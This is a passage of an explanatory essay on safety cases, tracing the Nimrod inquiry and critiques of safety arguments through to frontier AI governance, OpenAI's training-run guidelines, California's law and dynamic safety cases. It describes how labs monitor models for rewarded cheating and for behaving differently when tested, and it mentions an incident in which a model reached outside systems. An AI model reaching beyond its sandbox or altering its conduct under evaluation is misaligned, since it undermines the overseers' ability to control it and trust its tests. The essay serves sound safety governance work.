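Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind the people writing them that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. He wanted them to be short and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also endorsed a suggestion from two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a case should be an argument that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". The ministry later rejected risk cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, but Britain did get an independent regulator for military aviation in 2010.

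Writing the case in-house is less obviously good advice for AI. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case knew too little about how crews used the aircraft. The people who write a frontier AI safety case usually know the model better than anyone else, but they work for a company that wants to release it.

### Fallacies in other cases

Safety arguments for other systems have had flaws too. In 2006, the year the Nimrod crashed, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a study that found fallacies in all three of the real safety arguments it examined, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss nuclear waste repository.

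The fallacies included leaving out important evidence, generalising from too few examples, using ambiguous words, and assuming that a whole system has the properties of its parts. The company would commit the last of these if it argued that the shuttle service was acceptably safe because each hazard was acceptably unlikely. A program that checks whether the boxes in a diagram connect properly would find few of these fallacies, because they depend on the meaning of the text in the boxes.

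Three arguments are a small sample, and the researchers had to use their own judgement about what counted as a fallacy. A fallacy in a safety case also doesn't make the system dangerous. A good repository can have a badly argued case, though the regulator then has less reason to believe the repository is good.

### Does arguing for safety distort judgement?

In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson warned about confirmation bias, which can affect honest and competent engineers as well as careless ones. Unlike a safety case, traditional hazard analysis starts by assuming that the system can hurt someone, and the analyst tries to find out how. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that their system was unsafe.

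Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar complaint about frontier AI in 2025. He thought writing a safety case would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He also expected that AI companies would often be unable to make a strong case and would carry on regardless. He worried that people would then spend their time on tests that might reassure readers but would not change anyone's plans if the results were alarming. He preferred that companies report the risks they find and collect evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

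Events have partly contradicted him. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. But the pause came after the incident in which a model had reached outside systems, not because a reviewer had rejected a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long known about the problem Greenblatt describes and call it "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They blame it on starting the safety case late, which is also their criticism of frontier safety cases. They argue that if a team gathers evidence about risks from the start of the design, collecting evidence and writing the case are the same activity. This addresses the complaint that safety cases take time away from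 finding risks. It addresses Leveson's objection less well, because engineers who have argued for their design from the start may be more attached to it than a team that joined recently.

Joshua Clymer, lead author on the six-step method described earlier, has found that thinking about safety cases improves his judgement. It led him to consider faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model. The exercise may affect people differently if their bonus depends on the conclusion.

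Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommends Kelly's 2008 list of seven traps to avoid. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers explain away a defect because a redesign would cost too much. The shuttle company would fall into this trap if it wrote that its cameras lose pedestrians in low sun, but that this is acceptable because most of the route is in shade. Another trap is having people skilled at building an argument but nobody skilled at attacking one.

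The most direct remedy for bias is to pay somebody to argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", written to show that the danger is too high. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities have already rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This objection seems weak, because the ministry's decision concerned Haddon-Cave's risk case, which was a new form for a single document. That decision is little evidence about whether to add a second document, written by people with the opposite task.

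### How little anyone has measured

Leveson also complained that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write a case, and did not examine whether the method works. This is still largely true.

Serious accidents are too rare for accident figures to show whether safety cases work. Suppose ten occur in a group of industries without safety cases and five in an equally large group with them. If the true rates were the same, luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable to safety cases about 15% of the time. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, along with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, for instance, responsibility for offshore safety moved to a different regulator at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases.

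Leveson's preferred alternatives have the same problem. She has praised SUBSAFE, a programme of strict certification and objective evidence that the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The navy has never lost a submarine certified under it, which is impressive, but it is hard to judge how much the programme contributed because no comparable fleet operated without it.

There is also very little evidence on whether human reviewers agree with each other. The low agreement scores reported earlier were for language models. In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR accepted the conclusion but not all the sub-claims, so two parties can give the same verdict on a case while disagreeing about some of the claims behind it.

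A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the safety case format helps readers notice mistakes. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a safety case, give it to 30 reviewers, give another 30 the same evidence as an ordinary report, and count how many faults each reviewer finds. This would not show that safety cases prevent accidents.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases in training to work.

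Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, the training team documents a safety argument covering the model's alignment, the sandbox that contains it and the monitoring of its behaviour. For alignment, the team has to check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and track whether the model notices when it is being tested and behaves differently.

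A member of another team then writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond to it. After that, the case goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

The veto makes a large difference if the reviewers think independently. Suppose a case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. A majority vote would stop the run 50% of the time, while letting any one reviewer stop it would raise that to 87.5%. But three executives who read the same summary are likely to miss the same things. The Nimrod case also passed through three organisations, and each left the reading to the others.

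If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run stops automatically. This is a sensible default because a run shouldn't continue when nobody is responding to its alerts. But it doesn't ensure that anyone investigates, since an engineer woken at night can acknowledge the alert and go back to sleep. The guidelines address this indirectly by using performance reviews to hold senior leaders accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents.

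The team also needs a plan to pause all related runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the case. It should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). That model may have generated training data for another model or graded its answers, so stopping the misaligned model would not remove its influence.

OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. The company could also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

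The dissenting report is the best part of the proposal because it makes someone responsible for challenging the safety case, which nobody did for the Nimrod. But it is more useful against a bad argument than against a bad requirement. Suppose the dissenter agrees with the training team's estimate of the risk but thinks OpenAI has no right to impose that much risk on the public. Everyone who would hear this objection works for OpenAI or sits on its oversight bodies. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the case, but they would check it against a level of risk that the company has chosen.

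### Who outside the company can object

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which lets outsiders hold a company to its own commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports on a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. In its framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for three releases, among them GPT-6 Astra, and alleges that OpenAI broke the law each time. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

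The watchdog could make this complaint only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, points out that the law leaves companies to choose their own rules. A company that promised to "assess risks appropriately" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise, so the law may reward vague frameworks. The law also gives outsiders no direct way to complain that a rule is too weak. Ziosi (2026) observes in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

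Britain has taken a softer approach. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out technical practices that the government's experts consider urgent. The institute hopes that its work will later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

Without a common requirement, companies can draw different conclusions about whether to continue. In the same month that OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but outsiders had no shared limit to compare them against.

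METR's reviews are the closest Anthropic has to an outside examination of its whole argument. METR can publish criticism but cannot block a release. It also had to apply its own understanding of "very low", so it and Anthropic might have agreed on the words while having different probabilities in mind.

Driverless-car companies go through a more formal version of the same process. UL 4600, the American standard, calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. But it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the assessor mostly checks whether the case is complete and shows that the vehicle meets the company's own criterion. The company normally pays for the assessment. In Britain and the EU, a public authority can go further and refuse to allow the vehicle on the road.

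The main difference is who sets the requirement. Someone who thinks "careful and competent" is too low a standard for British vehicles can answer a consultation, write to an MP or campaign to change the Act. A company wrote the "very low" standard for a language model, so anyone who thinks it is too weak has to persuade that company.

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that nobody outside a lab can confirm that the model its testers examined is the one customers use, or that the published transcript is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems whose components each have a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The shuttle company could publish such fingerprints, and the parents could then have an engineer check that the vehicle outside the school runs the software the city approved, while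 remaining free to object to that software.

### What should reopen the case

An accepted case describes one system in one place under one set of requirements. At least five kinds of change should prompt a review.

| Change | Shuttle example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The monthly update retrains the camera network | Every claim that relies on tests of the old network |
| Incident | A shuttle stops in front of a fire engine | The branch that failed, and why the review missed it |
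| New use | The company adds a night service | The context boxes, and the assumption that people are visible from 9 metres |
| Changed law | Parliament raises the standard for automated vehicles | The top-level claim and every number derived from it |
| Changed public view | Residents who welcomed the trial now object to the risk | The acceptance criterion, and who should set it |

"Incident" has to include near misses. In November 2004, while the Nimrod safety case was still in preparation, the hot-air duct ruptured on another aircraft, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Crews had also reported fuel leaks since the 1970s, but people had grown used to them because no disaster followed, which is called the normalisation of deviance. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which events count as incidents. For the shuttle, the rule might be that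 any emergency stop within one metre of a person reopens the branch on collisions.

A change in the law is easier to notice, and companies already plan for it. OpenAI, for example, says it will update its governance framework as regulatory requirements change.

Reviewing the criterion on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, would catch slow changes that no single event reveals. Public opinion can change in this way. People may accept a few injuries from a new technology and stop accepting them once it becomes ordinary. They may also become more tolerant after the shuttle has taken them to hospital appointments for three years. The standard can also change while opinion stays the same. If better brakes reduce the injury crash rate of careful and competent drivers from 0.5 to 0.4 per million kilometres, a shuttle at 0.45 no longer matches them, even though the shuttle has not changed.

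### Cases that update themselves

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which engineers identify the claims they are least sure of, monitor data from the working system that bear on those claims, analyse how the data affect the argument, and respond by changing the system or the case. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in 2024. Their proposal uses safety performance indicators (measurements with thresholds that show when a claim may no longer hold) and software that warns the people responsible.

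For the shuttle, one indicator could track the distance at which the cameras first detect each person who steps into the street. If the cameras first detect more than one person in 1,000 at less than 9 metres, the software flags the visibility assumption and every claim that depends on it. The company could lower the speed limit the same day, instead of learning about the parked vans at the next annual review.

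The indicator omits anyone the cameras never detect, so the company would need a second source of data, such as passenger reports or a sample of video that people check by hand.

Flagging the right claims also requires good records of what depends on what. Adler and Klaes describe modular assurance cases that help with this, in which the supplier of each component states what it guarantees and what it needs from the other components. If a new camera takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a person instead of 0.3, the company can see that this exceeds the time allowed in the braking argument. It may be able to leave the argument about the doors unchanged.

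An indicator can warn that a claim has become false, but not that people have stopped caring about it or started caring about something else. Those changes enter at the top of the tree, and people have to work through their effects on the sub-claims below. Suppose the regulator halves its limit and the company halves each of the allowances beneath it:

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million km | 0.5 | 0.25 |
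| Share allowed for collisions with people outside | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Failures to stop when someone steps out | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Track runs needed without a failure | 30,000 | 60,000 |

If the company has done 30,000 runs without a failure, its test report is still accurate, but it now provides only half the evidence the case needs. The company cannot make up the shortfall by moving allowance from another branch, because the old figure for collisions alone exceeds the new total. The sub-claim that the brakes act within 0.5 seconds is also still true, but it is again unclear whether that is quick enough.

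Loosening the limit causes less work, since evidence that supported 0.5 also supports 1.0. Changing what the limit covers is more disruptive. If the council replaced the regulator's limit with the association's, the branch on hard braking would no longer support the top-level claim, because the association's limit does not cover passengers. The company should still keep that branch and mark it as unnecessary for the present requirement. If the company deleted it, a later update could make the braking harsher without anyone noticing.

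The company will also save a lot of work if its track log includes the speed, the braking force and the distance to the dummy for every run, as well as the verdict. When somebody changes the definition of a pass, an engineer can then score the old runs against the new requirement in an afternoon. If the log contained only verdicts, the company would have to repeat the runs.
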